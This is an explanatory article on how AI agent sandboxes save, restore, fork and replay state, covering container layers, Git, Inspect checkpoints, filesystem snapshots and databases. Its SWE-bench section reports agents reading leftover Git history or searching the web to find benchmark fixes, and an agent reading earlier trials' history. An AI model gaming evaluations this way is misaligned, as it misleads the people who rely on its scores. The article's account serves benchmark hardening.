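# Snapshot, checkpoint and restore mechanisms in AI agent sandboxes

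## What must be restored before an agent's run can branch?

Checkpointing saves the state of a running computation so that it can continue later from that point. Operators of long batch jobs and scientific simulations adopted it decades ago, because without it a crash in the last hour would mean starting over. People who test and train AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, have another reason to use it, because they often want to go back to the middle of a run and let the model try something else.

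Besides the model, such a run needs a sandbox and a harness. The sandbox is the isolated container or virtual machine in which the agent's commands run. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and network but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel. The harness is the program that connects the model to the sandbox, runs its tool calls and manages trials. *Sandbox Agents*, OpenAI's guide for developers, makes the usual division, in which the harness handles model calls, approvals and recovery, and the sandbox handles files, commands and network ports.

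A turn is one model response plus the tool calls it causes and their results. It may contain several shell commands or none. A run's trajectory is its sequence of turns, and the prefix is the part of the trajectory before a chosen branch point. The transcript is the record of messages and tool results that the model receives as input.

### Why shortening the transcript is not enough

An agent that works purely in text can easily return to an earlier step if the harness deletes the later messages from its transcript. The model carries nothing else over from one call to the next, so its next response is drawn from the same probabilities as if those messages had never existed. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) builds a search method on this property. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that repeatedly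 picks a promising earlier position, tries several moves from it and uses the results to decide where to look next. The algorithm normally needs a model of the environment that can undo moves. Zhou and colleagues did without one because, they argued, a program can reset to any step in many language tasks by pasting in the earlier text.

The tasks Zhou and colleagues used suited their assumption that an agent can revert to an earlier state. In one, the agent answered questions by looking things up in Wikipedia, which doesn't change Wikipedia. In the programming tests, each action was a complete solution, so no unfinished work carried over from one step to the next. They list the assumption among the method's limitations and acknowledge that some environments may not allow an agent to revert.

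A sandbox with a shell is such an environment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives three everyday commands as examples: `rm` deletes files, `sed` can rewrite them in place, and `pip install` adds a Python package. `pip install` downloads the package, writes its files to the sandbox's disk and sometimes replaces other packages that it depends on. Deleting the few lines of output it adds to the transcript removes the model's record of the installation but leaves the installed files in place. The next branch then starts with the package already installed, and if it succeeds, its success may depend on a step missing from its transcript.

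The opposite mismatch occurs when the transcript survives but the sandbox is lost. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) took tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that their agents had already solved in undisturbed runs. They crashed each run once at a random point and restored only the chat history. Between 8% and 13% of the tasks still succeeded. Those runs replayed recorded model responses, so the agent could not notice and repair the damage. In a smaller test on 50 tasks with a live model, 28% succeeded, which is still too low for a dependable recovery method.

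Coding assistants already let users restore part of an earlier state. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes a rewind menu that can restore the conversation, the code, or both. Restoring the code undoes edits made with Claude Code's own file-editing tools, but not changes that shell commands made to files. In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) give `npm install`, the JavaScript counterpart of `pip install`, as an example of a command whose changes such per-file snapshots cannot capture.

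### Six changes and eight kinds of state

Suppose an agent is repairing a small web application. By the end of turn ten it has done six things:

1. It has edited `app.py`, the application's source file.
2. It has installed a package.
3. It has run `export DEBUG=1` in its shell, which sets a variable that later commands from that shell inherit.
4. It has started a web server that counts requests in memory. The counter stands at 7.
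5. It has written a row to a SQLite file. SQLite is a database library that keeps a whole database in an ordinary file.
6. It has created a ticket in a remote issue tracker.

On turn eleven the agent upgrades the package and restarts the server, and the application stops working. The developer wants a different turn eleven. Cutting the transcript back to turn ten leaves the upgraded package on disk and the counter at zero. What the developer needs back is spread over several kinds of state:

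| Kind of state | What belongs to it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Source code, installed packages, databases on disk, caches, temporary files | `app.py`, the package, the SQLite file |
| Process memory | Variables, loaded code and threads of running programs | The counter at 7 |
| Open files and other kernel records | Which files and pipes a process has open, its position in each, process numbers | The port on which the server listens |
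| Shell session | Current directory, exported variables, background jobs, the attached terminal | `DEBUG=1` |
| Network connections | Live links between programs, inside the sandbox or across its edge | A client still connected to the server |
| Clocks and random numbers | The time that programs read, the internal state of random-number generators | The time written in the server's log |
| Remote state | Data in outside services that the agent can change | The ticket |
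| Transcript | Messages and tool results | The record of turns one to ten |

Some of these rows overlap, since a shell is itself a process and `DEBUG=1` sits in its memory. The shell has its own row because harnesses handle shells so differently. According to DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, most mainstream sandboxes run each command in a new terminal, so the variable is gone by the next command even if nothing is restored. DAPLab's own system keeps one shell alive across checkpoints. The group found this harder than expected because an interactive shell depends on a terminal device, so saving the shell process alone is not enough. The server in the example started after the `export` command and inherited its own copy of `DEBUG=1`. If a restore brings back the server but opens a new shell, the variable is set in the server but not in the shell.

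A snapshot of the sandbox may capture only one end of a network connection. Clocks and random numbers are easier to overlook. A process that resumes an hour later typically reads the current time, and a login token in its memory may have expired by then. A program's random-number generator usually keeps its state in memory, so two branches that start from the same saved memory draw the same "random" numbers until something reseeds them. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* that a restore cannot undo a request the agent has already sent to a remote system.

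The kinds of state also refer to one another, which is why Dong and colleagues insist on capturing files and processes at the same logical moment. The server loaded `app.py` when it started. If the harness restores an older `app.py` on disk but leaves the server running, the server will still answer requests with the newer code it loaded.

### Where the agent itself runs

Where the transcript is stored depends on where the agent program runs. Wu and colleagues distinguish an agent-in-a-sandbox, which runs as a process inside the sandbox next to the files it edits, from an agent-with-a-sandbox, which runs elsewhere and sends commands in. Harbor, a framework for running agents on benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench, supports both arrangements and installs most of its integrated agents in the container.

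Chase (2026), in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, compares running an agent inside the sandbox with running it outside. An agent inside has direct access to the files and behaves much as it would on a developer's laptop, but the API keys for model calls must then normally be in the sandbox too. Running the agent outside keeps its keys and conversation out of the sandbox, but every command must travel over the network. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes Anthropic's move from the first arrangement to the second. The company initially put the harness, the sandbox and the event log in one container, and when that container failed, the session was lost. Now, when a container fails, the harness receives a tool-call error and can set up a new container from a standard recipe, although the recipe alone would not restore running state such as a counter at 7.

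When the harness runs outside the sandbox, branching requires it to save both the transcript and the sandbox and to track which versions go together. If a crash interrupts a command, the agent is still waiting for the result, but the restored sandbox has no trace of the command. Crab, built by Wu and colleagues, logs each command before passing it on and issues it again after the restore.

When the agent runs inside the sandbox, a snapshot that includes running processes also includes the agent's own memory. That memory changes on almost every turn, so saving it each time adds a lot of overhead, and Crab ignores those changes when deciding whether a process needs saving. As a result, a restored agent's memory can be older than its files. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the agent writes "a" to a file and then appends "b" on turn three, so the file should contain "ab". If a restore pairs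 the files from after turn three with the agent's memory from after turn two, the agent repeats turn three and the file reads "abb". Crab avoids this by answering the agent's repeated requests from stored responses, without running the actions again, until the agent has caught up.

### Reset, restore, rollback, fork and replay

A snapshot is a saved version of some or all of a sandbox's state, and how much it holds varies considerably between products. In OpenAI's toolkit, a snapshot is the saved contents of the workspace, from which a new sandbox session can start. The toolkit stores the harness's progress in a separate record, and the information for reconnecting to an existing session in another. *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a talk by an infrastructure engineer at OpenAI, also describes snapshots that restore a disk but not the memory of live processes. Whether restoring a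 snapshot also restores the counter therefore depends on which product made the snapshot.

A checkpoint is a point in a run that can be restored from one or more snapshots. These snapshots can come from different turns. If a turn changes only files, Crab saves the files and pairs them with the last saved process state, which is still accurate.

The operations differ in where they land and in what becomes of the work done since:

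- A reset puts the sandbox back to the start of the task, before turn one. In the example everything goes except the ticket.
- A restore rebuilds the saved state, here that of turn ten.
- A rollback is a restore that discards what the same run did later, here the failed upgrade.
- A fork starts a separate copy of the sandbox from a saved or live state. The original can carry on, and each continuation is a branch.
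- A replay uses no saved mid-run state. The harness takes a fresh sandbox and runs the recorded actions of turns one to ten again.

DAPLab's sample code rolls back in this sense. It takes a snapshot, tries one fix, restores the snapshot, and tries another fix in the same session. Wang and Zheng's design instead forks, running several branches at once while their common parent is frozen. The first branch to succeed commits its changes to the parent, and the system invalidates the others.

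Replay needs only a log, but its running time grows with the length of the prefix, and it isn't guaranteed to reach the same state. The package index may serve a newer version than it did the first time. The counter reaches 7 only if something resends the same seven requests. Unless the harness intercepts the call to the issue tracker, replay creates a second ticket.

### Copy-on-write

Copy-on-write avoids the waste of making a full copy of the disk and memory for every branch. Copies share their data until one of them changes it, and the system then duplicates only the changed part. In an example from Bhardwaj's talk, a disk image has three blocks containing A, B and C. A writable copy at first shares all three blocks with the original. When the sandbox replaces B with B2, the system stores B2 in a new block that belongs only to the copy. The copy now contains A, B2 and C, while the original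 still contains A, B and C, and the shared blocks A and C are stored only once.

If a second branch replaces C with C2, it contains A, B and C2, and neither branch's change appears in the other. The original and its two branches together occupy five blocks, whereas three full copies would occupy nine.

Both files and memory can be shared between branches and copied only when one branch modifies them, but the unit of copying differs. BranchFS, a filesystem built by Wang and Zheng, copies a whole file the first time a branch modifies it. This is simple and works fine for source code, but a one-byte change to a large database duplicates the entire database. For memory, the unit is the page, commonly four kilobytes. Linux's `fork` system call, which creates a new process from an existing one, lets parent and child share each page until one of them writes to it.

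Sharing saves more when each step changes less. In a tree search over code-repair tasks, Dong and colleagues found that an average step changed about 0.005% of the filesystem and 12.2% of process memory. Sharing therefore saves a great deal for files and noticeably less for memory.

### What the operations are for

The simplest and most common use is to start every trial of an evaluation in a clean environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends this and reports that, in the company's own tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the git history left by earlier trials. Best-of-N sampling needs little more, because the harness runs N attempts from the same starting state and keeps the one that scores best.

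Tree search needs states from the middle of a run because it keeps returning to earlier positions. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the scores of its own attempts (called rollouts), can start rollouts from the initial state or from intermediate ones. Dong and colleagues contrast the training method GRPO, which starts all its rollouts from the same initial state, with Tree-GRPO, which branches extra rollouts from intermediate states so that they share a prefix.

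Crash recovery requires frequent checkpoints, most of which are never restored. It becomes more valuable as runs get longer, and Bhardwaj mentions a personal run of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that lasted roughly three days. Wu and colleagues add the case of cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at short notice, where a checkpoint lets the agent continue on another machine.

Finally, a researcher may want to try an action that the agent did not take, for instance to learn whether the application would have kept working if the agent had left the package alone on turn eleven. This use is the most demanding, because any other difference between the restored state and the original could also explain a different result.

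## What does a fresh container restore?

After the failed upgrade on turn eleven, the developer can restore a working sandbox most quickly by deleting the container and starting another from the same image. An image is a stored set of files from which containers start, and it includes a few settings, such as the first command to run. Starting again from the image returns the sandbox to its state before turn one. Benchmarks need this reset between trials, but the developer loses the work from turns one to ten along with the failed upgrade. To get back to turn ten, the harness must either save a new image during the run or repeat the recorded commands in a fresh container.

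### Layers and digests

Developers usually describe an image in a Dockerfile, a text file of instructions to start from an existing image, copy in files and run commands. Docker, the best-known container software, stores the result of each instruction that changes files as a separate layer. Each layer holds only the differences from the layer before it, according to Docker's *Storage drivers*. The image in the running example might have the Ubuntu operating system at the bottom, Python and some libraries above that, and the application's source code at the top. These layers are all read-only. For each container, Docker adds one writable layer that starts empty and stores everything the container writes to its own filesystem.

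Since image layers never change, any number of containers can share them. In Docker's example, five containers started from one 7.75 MB image each have a writable layer that takes up 0 bytes at first. A file deleted by a later layer still counts towards the image's size, although containers can't see it. For example, if one instruction builds a program and the next removes the build cache, the cache stays in the earlier layer.

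Each layer has a digest, a number computed from its contents with the SHA-256 hash function. Changing a single byte gives a different digest. The image also has a digest, computed from a short file that lists the digests of its layers and settings. A harness that requests an image by digest therefore gets the same bytes every time or an error. A tag such as `ubuntu:22.04` is a name that the publisher can move to a newer image at any time.

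### One edit and one deletion

OverlayFS is a Linux filesystem that presents one or more lower directories and an upper directory as a single directory tree. It only reads the lower directories but can write to the upper one. Docker's classic storage driver uses the image's layers as the lower directories and the container's writable layer as the upper one. Fresh installations of Docker 29 and later manage layers through a different component, but Docker's *OverlayFS storage driver* describes a replacement that is also based on OverlayFS, so the mechanism is still relevant.

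Suppose `app.py` came with the image and the agent now edits it:

1. The editor asks to open `app.py` for writing. OverlayFS looks for the name in the upper directory, doesn't find it, and searches the lower directories from the top down until it does.
2. OverlayFS checks that the folder containing the file also exists in the upper directory, and creates it if necessary.
3. It creates a new `app.py` there with the same owner, permissions and modification time, and copies the data across.
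4. It connects the editor to the copy. The agent's new line goes into the upper `app.py`, and the image's version stays as it was.

Brown's *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, calls the copying in steps 2 and 3 copy-up. It happens once per file, because later lookups find the upper version first. As in BranchFS, even a small change copies the whole file. Changing a file's permissions can also trigger a copy, as can opening it for writing without changing it.

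The deletion happens during the package installation, for example when `pip` replaces an older library that came with the image and deletes one of its files, `old.py`. OverlayFS can't remove files from a read-only layer, so it puts a marker called a whiteout, with the same name, in the upper directory. Any later lookup of `old.py` finds the whiteout and fails as if the file didn't exist. If a file exists only in the upper directory, OverlayFS deletes it without leaving a marker.

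| File | In the image (lower) | In the container (upper) | What the agent finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| `app.py` | Original | Edited copy | Edited copy |
| `old.py` | Original | Whiteout | No file |
| An untouched library | Original | Nothing | Original |
| SQLite file created by the agent | Nothing | Whole file | Whole file |

An image layer packaged for transfer also needs a marker to record a deletion. In the Open Container Initiative's *Image Layer Filesystem Changeset* specification, a layer is an archive of added and changed files, and an empty file named `.wh.old.py` records that `old.py` was deleted. A program that only unpacked the archive over the older files would leave both `old.py` and the marker in the directory.

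The merged view differs from an ordinary filesystem in a few ways that can cause problems for programs. If a program opens a file from the image for reading and then opens it again for writing, the second open triggers copy-up, but the first still refers to the image's version. The program can then write new text and fail to read it back through the first open. Docker says that yum, a package installer, has this problem unless a special plugin is installed.

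### Starting every trial alike

SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, has a separate image for each task, containing the project's code as it stood just before its developers resolved the issue. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, describes building each image in three stages. The base stage installs Ubuntu and common tools, the environment stage adds the project's dependencies, and the instance stage adds the code at the right commit. The 850 tasks from Django, a web framework, share 12 environment images. Counted separately, the images total 3,129 GiB, but their distinct layers occupy 684 GiB. Epoch AI reduced that to 67 GiB, partly by moving large downloads from the instance stage to the environment stage so that more images could share them.

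Terminal-Bench also runs its command-line tasks in containers. According to DAPLab, most sandboxing frameworks mainly support attempts that start from a clean image and run to completion. DAPLab used this approach as the baseline in a Terminal-Bench experiment, running the agent 20 times and keeping the best trajectory.

Deleting a container stops its processes and removes its writable layer. This reliably resets everything the container owned because it doesn't depend on a list of what the agent changed. Other cleanup methods can more easily miss something. According to Dong and colleagues, the coding-agent frameworks SWE-agent and OpenHands reset the repository inside the sandbox with the version-control program Git. In the running example, that would restore `app.py` but leave the server running and the package installed, because `pip` normally puts packages outside the repository. Restarting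 the container wouldn't be enough either, because the writable layer remains until someone deletes the container.

### Volumes, caches and moving tags

A volume is storage that Docker attaches to a container from outside its layers. Docker recommends volumes for databases and other write-heavy work because they avoid the overhead of copy-up. Volumes also remain after the container is removed. If the SQLite file in the example is on a volume, the agent's row will still be there when a new container is attached to that volume. The same is true of any host directory that the harness mounts into the container.

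Harness developers often share a package cache between trials in this way to save download time. An agent in a later trial may then install a package it could not have downloaded, or get a version that an earlier agent fetched. Even without a volume, the host keeps recently read files in memory and shares them between containers that use the same layers. This can make a later trial faster without changing what a program reads. The speedup matters if the task has a time limit or measures speed.

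A new container can also differ from the last one because the image has changed. *PROBE* (2026), a bug-finding benchmark, instructs its image builders to specify Python's full version, `3.10.16`, because a tag with only the minor version, such as `3.10`, will point to something newer in a future rebuild. Epoch AI's SWE-bench images carry only the tag `latest`, so their names alone don't fix their contents. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) avoids the problem by pinning each task to a digest and certifying that exact image, so a rebuild from the same recipe would not count as the same task.

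Pinning the image doesn't fix the versions of packages that a start-up script downloads for each new container. Two trials a month apart may get different versions, and a trial during a network failure may get none. It is safer to install everything while building the image. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), the agent that defines a task's image has network access, but the tests later run with networking disabled, so they fail if the agent left out a package they need. Some older tasks can't run this way. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* covers runs on a human-checked subset of 500 tasks, but excludes 16 that don't run reliably on Epoch's systems, typically because a test needs the network or the code doesn't work with its listed dependencies.

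### Fixes from the future in SWE-bench images

Identical trials can all contain the same mistake. The best-documented case is the Git history in SWE-bench images. Each task's setup script cloned the whole repository, including every commit made up to the day of cloning. It then ran `git reset --hard` to return the files to the commit before the fix, and `git remote remove origin` to remove the link to the online copy. This left the correct working files in place, but the fix was still in the stored history.

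When Epoch AI published its images, it noted that an agent could check out a Git tag (a name for a particular commit, often a release) from after the fix, or recover commits that no branch pointed to. It thought this was unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time. In 2025, researchers at Meta reported that agents were finding fixes this way. On Hacker News, one member of the SWE-bench team called it "a classic bug" and said the team had patched it. The existing code for hiding later history had proved insufficient. Another member said the problem had surfaced late partly because it seemed to affect only more recent models.

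The correction removed later history from the SWE-bench images, and the maintainers did more cleanup in early 2026. The correction did not reach copies that other people had already stored. Jain admits in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis from the coding-tool company Cursor, that the company's own images predated the fix. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) found that SWE-bench Verified was clean but that SWE-bench Pro, a separate but similar benchmark, still shipped the commits that contained the answers. Cutting off the network doesn't help, because the agent can read the history offline with `git log --all`.

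*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measured the effect of the commit history alone by running eight models on its 300 tasks, with the same harness, before and after removing the later commits. Those commits had remained because the image-building code it used for SWE-bench-Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, had cleaned only the Python repositories. No model scored higher after the removal. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Scores vary between runs, so the smaller drops mean little individually, but all eight models would rarely score the same or lower by chance.

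Jain reports larger drops on SWE-bench Pro after blocking access to both the Git history and the public web. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Blocking the web probably caused most of the drop for Opus. An AI auditor read 731 Opus trajectories and found that the model looked up the fix online in 57% and searched the Git history in 9%.

Removing Git history completely takes care. *Arctic-SWE* deletes every branch and tag, clears the reflog, and then has Git delete all unreachable commits. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* goes further and builds a new repository from only the permitted commits, on the grounds that unreachable ones can remain after Git's cleanup. *PROBE* keeps a single commit with no earlier history. This is simple, but some packages get their version number from Git tags and fail to build without them, so *PROBE*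 has to supply the version separately.

Other files can also show when an image was built. In one task Jain describes, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool, using the copy installed in the image. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the answer. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* removes caches, leftover copies of the later code, and package records that name a future version. Its audit of repaired images also found names of hidden tests in the layers.

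### Saving turn ten with `docker commit`

The command `docker commit` creates a new image from a running container. Docker saves the contents of the writable layer as a new read-only layer on top of the existing ones, along with the container's settings. If the harness had run `docker commit` after turn ten, the new image would contain the edited `app.py`, the original version of the package, the whiteout for `old.py` and the SQLite file. The harness could start any number of containers from that image, each with its own empty writable layer, so file changes in one branch would not affect the others.

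The server and the agent's shell would be missing. According to DAPLab, a commit drops running services, background jobs, network sockets and shell state. A container started from the new image has the right files, but something has to launch the server again, and its counter then starts at 0. The variable `DEBUG=1` is also gone. An option of `docker commit` can partly fix this by writing the variable into the image's settings. Every process in the new container would then normally inherit `DEBUG=1`, even programs that never had it in the original run because they started before the `export`.

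The commit also excludes data in volumes. If the SQLite file is on a volume and the failed turn eleven changed the database, a container started from the turn-ten image with that volume attached will combine turn-ten code with turn-eleven data. Docker doesn't warn about this mismatch. To prevent it, the harness must save a copy of the volume when it commits the container.

By default, Docker pauses the container's processes during a commit, which reduces the risk that files change while it copies them. But pausing doesn't make a program finish its work, so the image won't include data the server hasn't yet written from memory to a file, and a half-written file will stay half-written. SQLite can usually recover from this if the image also includes the journal it keeps for repairing a database after a sudden stop.

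A harness could commit the container after every turn, but each commit saves the whole writable layer, including changes that earlier commits already saved. Starting a new container from each commit would avoid this duplication, but it would end the running processes every time, and Docker's OverlayFS driver supports at most 128 lower layers. Saving only the latest changes while the agent keeps working requires switching layers under a live container, which ordinary OverlayFS does not allow.

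### Replaying the first ten turns

Replay can bring back processes that a commit drops, because it reruns the recorded commands that started them. If the harness sends those commands to a single shell session, as in the original run, the `export` takes effect again and the server inherits the variable.

Building an image from a Dockerfile also replays recorded commands. SWE-bench's setup scripts specify packages in forms such as `asgiref >= 3.3.2`, which accepts any later version. Epoch AI explains that two builds of the same file can therefore produce different images, and that a build fails if a needed package has moved or disappeared. Epoch AI could not build 4 of the 2,294 images. It published the finished images partly so that others would not have to repeat the build.

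An agent's commands are harder to replay than a Dockerfile because the agent wrote each one after reading the output of the last. Suppose it ran `mktemp -d`, which creates a temporary directory with a random name, and then entered that directory with `cd /tmp/tmp.k3Xq9TzLwB`. On replay, `mktemp` picks a different name, so the `cd` command fails. Process IDs can also change between runs, so a recorded `kill 4127` may fail or stop the wrong process.

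Commands that read the clock give new results when replayed, so the agent's SQLite row may carry a different timestamp, and a command that deletes files older than a day may delete a different set. Replay also shortens the gaps between commands. In the original run, the model may have spent ten seconds composing its next command after launching the server, which gave the server time to start. A replay sends that command immediately and may get a refused connection. The harness can reproduce the original pauses, which makes replay slower, or wait until the server responds.

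The harness can avoid some of these differences by pinning package versions, serving downloads from a saved copy, fixing the seeds of programs that accept one, and intercepting calls such as the one that created the ticket. It can also compare each command's output with the recorded output and stop when they differ. That check raises false alarms over harmless differences such as timings, and it misses changes that a command doesn't print. For example, an installation run in quiet mode can bring in a newer library without printing anything, just as in the original run.

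Combining the two methods avoids much of this. The harness restores the files from a committed image, then reruns only the commands that set up the shell and start the server. Someone must decide which commands those are, and some of them may also change files. If the agent inserted its database row and launched the server in a single command, rerunning that command on the restored files adds a second row.

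## How can files be saved in the middle of a run?

Running `docker commit` after every turn saves the agent's earlier changes again each time, so frequent checkpoints need a method with less overhead. The harness can record the project in Git, back up a list of directories, take a copy-on-write snapshot of the disk, or add a new OverlayFS layer at each checkpoint. None of these methods saves running programs, and they differ considerably in which files they save.

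In the running example, suppose the project is in `/workspace/app`. The SQLite file, `app.db`, is in the same directory, and the project's `.gitignore` file tells Git to leave it out, as is common for local databases. `pip` installed the package under `/usr/local/lib`, where it also deleted `old.py`. A checkpoint after turn ten would then contain the following:

| | Git commit | Backup of `/workspace` | Snapshot of the whole disk | Layer over the whole filesystem |
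|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to `app.py` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Row in `app.db` | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Installed package | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion of `old.py` | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Request counter at 7 | No | No | No | No |
| What the next checkpoint adds | New versions of changed files | Changed data, or everything again | Changed blocks | Usually whole changed files |

### Git commits and worktrees

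Most coding tasks already come with a Git repository, so Git is the easiest method to adopt. The harness runs `git add -A` to include new files and then commits. To return to turn ten, it runs `git reset --hard` with that turn's commit, which restores every file the commit contains. Files the agent created later and never added to Git stay in place, so a stray configuration file from turn eleven can still affect the next attempt. `git clean` deletes such files, but if the harness also uses it to delete ignored files, it removes `app.db`, which Git cannot restore.

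For parallel branches, `git worktree` gives each branch its own working directory. The worktrees share one repository, though, so an agent in one can read another's commits with `git log --all`, just as agents could read later fixes in the SWE-bench images. An agent can also read checkpoints that the harness saves in the project's own repository. The harness can prevent this by committing them to a separate repository that the agent can't reach.

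According to Wang and Zheng, the agent frameworks LangChain and AutoGPT rely on Git's `stash` command, temporary directories or cloned containers. `git stash` sets uncommitted changes aside, but by default it leaves new files where they are.

Claude Code keeps copies of individual files instead of making commits. Anthropic lists several kinds of changes that a rewind doesn't undo, including those made by shell commands, most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), and edits to files with symbolic or hard links, which let one file appear under several names. Shell commands are the biggest gap. Wu and colleagues found that these commands made up 60% of tool calls in Terminal-Bench runs, and a command such as `python script.py` doesn't show which files it will change.

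### Backing up chosen directories with Inspect

Whole directories can be backed up without knowing which command changed what. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, does this so that evaluations lasting hours or days can survive a crash. According to the institute's *Agent Checkpointing*, Inspect saves the agent's messages, the event history and chosen directories in the sandbox. If a sample (one run of one task) fails, a retry starts a fresh container, runs the sandbox's setup script and writes the saved directories back. The agent can then continue, but the retry doesn't restore programs that were running.

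By default, Inspect makes a checkpoint every 500,000 tokens. Users can instead set an interval in turns or minutes, or have the agent's code request checkpoints. Inspect makes automatic checkpoints only at the end of a turn. It never interrupts a tool call, so a ten-minute build delays the checkpoint until the build has finished.

The default backup covers the home directory of the sandbox's user, which in the example contains neither the project nor the package. Adding `/workspace` to the configuration backs up `app.py` and `app.db`, but an explicit list replaces the default, so the user must also list the home directory to keep it. The package would still be missing after a restore unless the setup script installs it. The agent can avoid this by installing packages in a virtual environment, a directory with a project's own Python packages, inside `/workspace`.

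Inspect always skips directories named `.cache`, even inside a listed directory. This makes sense for `pip`'s downloads, but some programs keep files there that are hard to replace. Hugging Face's libraries, for example, store downloaded AI models in `~/.cache/huggingface` by default. A resumed agent that was using one of these models would have to download it again, which is impossible if the task has no network access.

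Inspect normally stores the directories with restic, a backup program that saves only the data that has changed since the previous checkpoint. Inspect has to copy restic into the sandbox first. It can also write a complete compressed archive at each checkpoint, using tools that nearly every image already has. Archives suit tasks that keep rewriting large files, such as training a model, because these tasks leave little unchanged data for restic to skip. The archives are unencrypted, unlike restic's backups.

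By default, an Inspect checkpoint can transfer at most 4 GiB from each sandbox. The first checkpoint made with restic contains everything, and the next one must send any data that the first failed to transfer, so one large directory can make every checkpoint fail. When a checkpoint fails, Inspect logs a warning and by default lets the run continue. If the run crashes before any checkpoint has succeeded, the sample starts again from the beginning.

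Some files block a restore altogether. Inspect writes the saved files back as root, the user with full control of the sandbox, so it refuses device files, sockets, named pipes (which programs use to pass data to each other) and files with the setuid bit, which makes a program run with the privileges of its owner instead of those of the user who starts it. A single setuid program in a saved directory prevents the whole sample from being resumed. This is a risk in security evaluations, where creating one may be part of the attack. Inspect applies these rules when it retries the sample, and the original sandbox may be gone by then.

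Inspect finishes each checkpoint by writing a small record file, and the checkpoint counts only once that file exists. If a crash happens before then, the retry discards the incomplete checkpoint and starts from the latest complete one. When the evaluation succeeds, Inspect deletes all checkpoints unless the user asks to keep them. This design is good for crash recovery but less useful to the developer in the example, because if Inspect had made a checkpoint after turn eleven, a retry would bring back the failed upgrade.

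### Snapshots that share disk blocks

ZFS and Btrfs are filesystems with built-in copy-on-write. When a program changes a block of a file, they normally write the new version to free space on the disk, then update the pointers that lead to it, up to the root of the tree that describes the filesystem. A snapshot keeps the old root. After the failed upgrade, the turn-ten root still leads to the original package, and the current root leads to the new one. Both roots share the blocks that haven't changed.

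According to its *Subvolumes* documentation, Btrfs makes a snapshot by writing pending changes from memory to disk and then copying the root. The time this takes therefore depends little on how much data the filesystem holds. For ZFS, another filesystem, Wu and colleagues measured snapshot times of at most 22 milliseconds.

A Btrfs snapshot covers one subvolume, a part of the filesystem that looks like an ordinary directory, and leaves out any subvolumes nested inside it. If the project's data directory were a separate subvolume, the snapshot would contain only an empty directory with that name. Administrators can use this to keep logs and databases out of a system rollback. In an agent's sandbox, a separate data subvolume would cause the same mismatch as a Docker volume.

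In ZFS, a rollback can destroy other checkpoints. According to the OpenZFS manual page *zfs-rollback.8*, the command normally accepts only the most recent snapshot. To reach an older one, the user must let ZFS destroy every snapshot taken after it. A tree search may need to return to those later states, so it should instead use clones, which are new writable filesystems that each start from a snapshot and leave the other snapshots intact.

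Filesystems without built-in snapshots, such as ext4, can get them from the device mapper, a part of the Linux kernel that works below the filesystem. It operates on numbered chunks of a disk, not on files. Before a program overwrites a chunk, the device mapper copies the old contents to a storage area that belongs to the snapshot, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Device-mapper snapshot support*. Each snapshot has its own area, so with ten snapshots of one disk, the device mapper may save the same old chunk ten times.

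The storage area can also fill up. The Linux kernel documentation gives an example with a 100 MB area for a 1 GB disk. If the agent installed a 150 MB package on that disk, the area would run out of space and the device mapper would disable the snapshot. The harness has to watch the remaining space and enlarge the area before it fills.

A snapshot shares its blocks with the original, so a damaged disk can ruin both. The Btrfs documentation warns against treating snapshots as backups for this reason. To continue a run on another machine, the harness needs a separate copy of the data, such as a restic backup.

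Whether restoring all the files is enough to recover from a crash depends on the task. In their crash tests, Wu and colleagues also restored the chat history and all the files but no processes. Every SWE-bench task still succeeded, compared with 28% of Terminal-Bench tasks for one agent and 42% for another. SWE-bench tasks are graded on the final code change, whereas many Terminal-Bench tasks depend on programs that are still running.

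### Snapshots of a running database

A snapshot captures the disk at one instant, even if a program is halfway through a change. The web server in the example keeps running between turns, so it may be adding a row to its database just as the harness takes the snapshot. Adding a row typically changes a page of the table and a page of an index, which the database uses to find rows quickly. If the snapshot falls between the two writes, the saved table has a row that the index doesn't list.

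Many databases can repair this because they use write-ahead logging, which means they write a description of each change to a log before changing their pages on disk. Changes that must happen together form a transaction, which commits when its last record, the commit record, is safely in the log. After a crash, the database reads the log from a point at which its pages were known to be complete and applies the logged changes again, which adds the missing index entry. A transaction without a commit record has no effect on the recovered data.

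A database server started from a restored snapshot behaves as it would after a crash. According to the documentation of PostgreSQL, a widely used server, a snapshot taken while it is running will work as long as it includes the log. If the data and the log are on different disks, the harness must snapshot both at exactly the same moment. PostgreSQL can also recover from a backup that a program such as `tar` made file by file while the data was changing, if the harness also backs up the log files needed to correct it.

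By default, SQLite saves the old pages in a journal so that it can undo an unfinished change. In its write-ahead mode, the newest rows may exist only in a second file, `app.db-wal`, until SQLite moves them into the main database file, `app.db`. A harness that copies only `app.db` can then lose those rows without any error message.

These repairs apply only to the database's own files, so any other half-written file stays that way. A restored branch can also lose a transaction that was still in progress when the snapshot was taken but committed a moment later in the original run.

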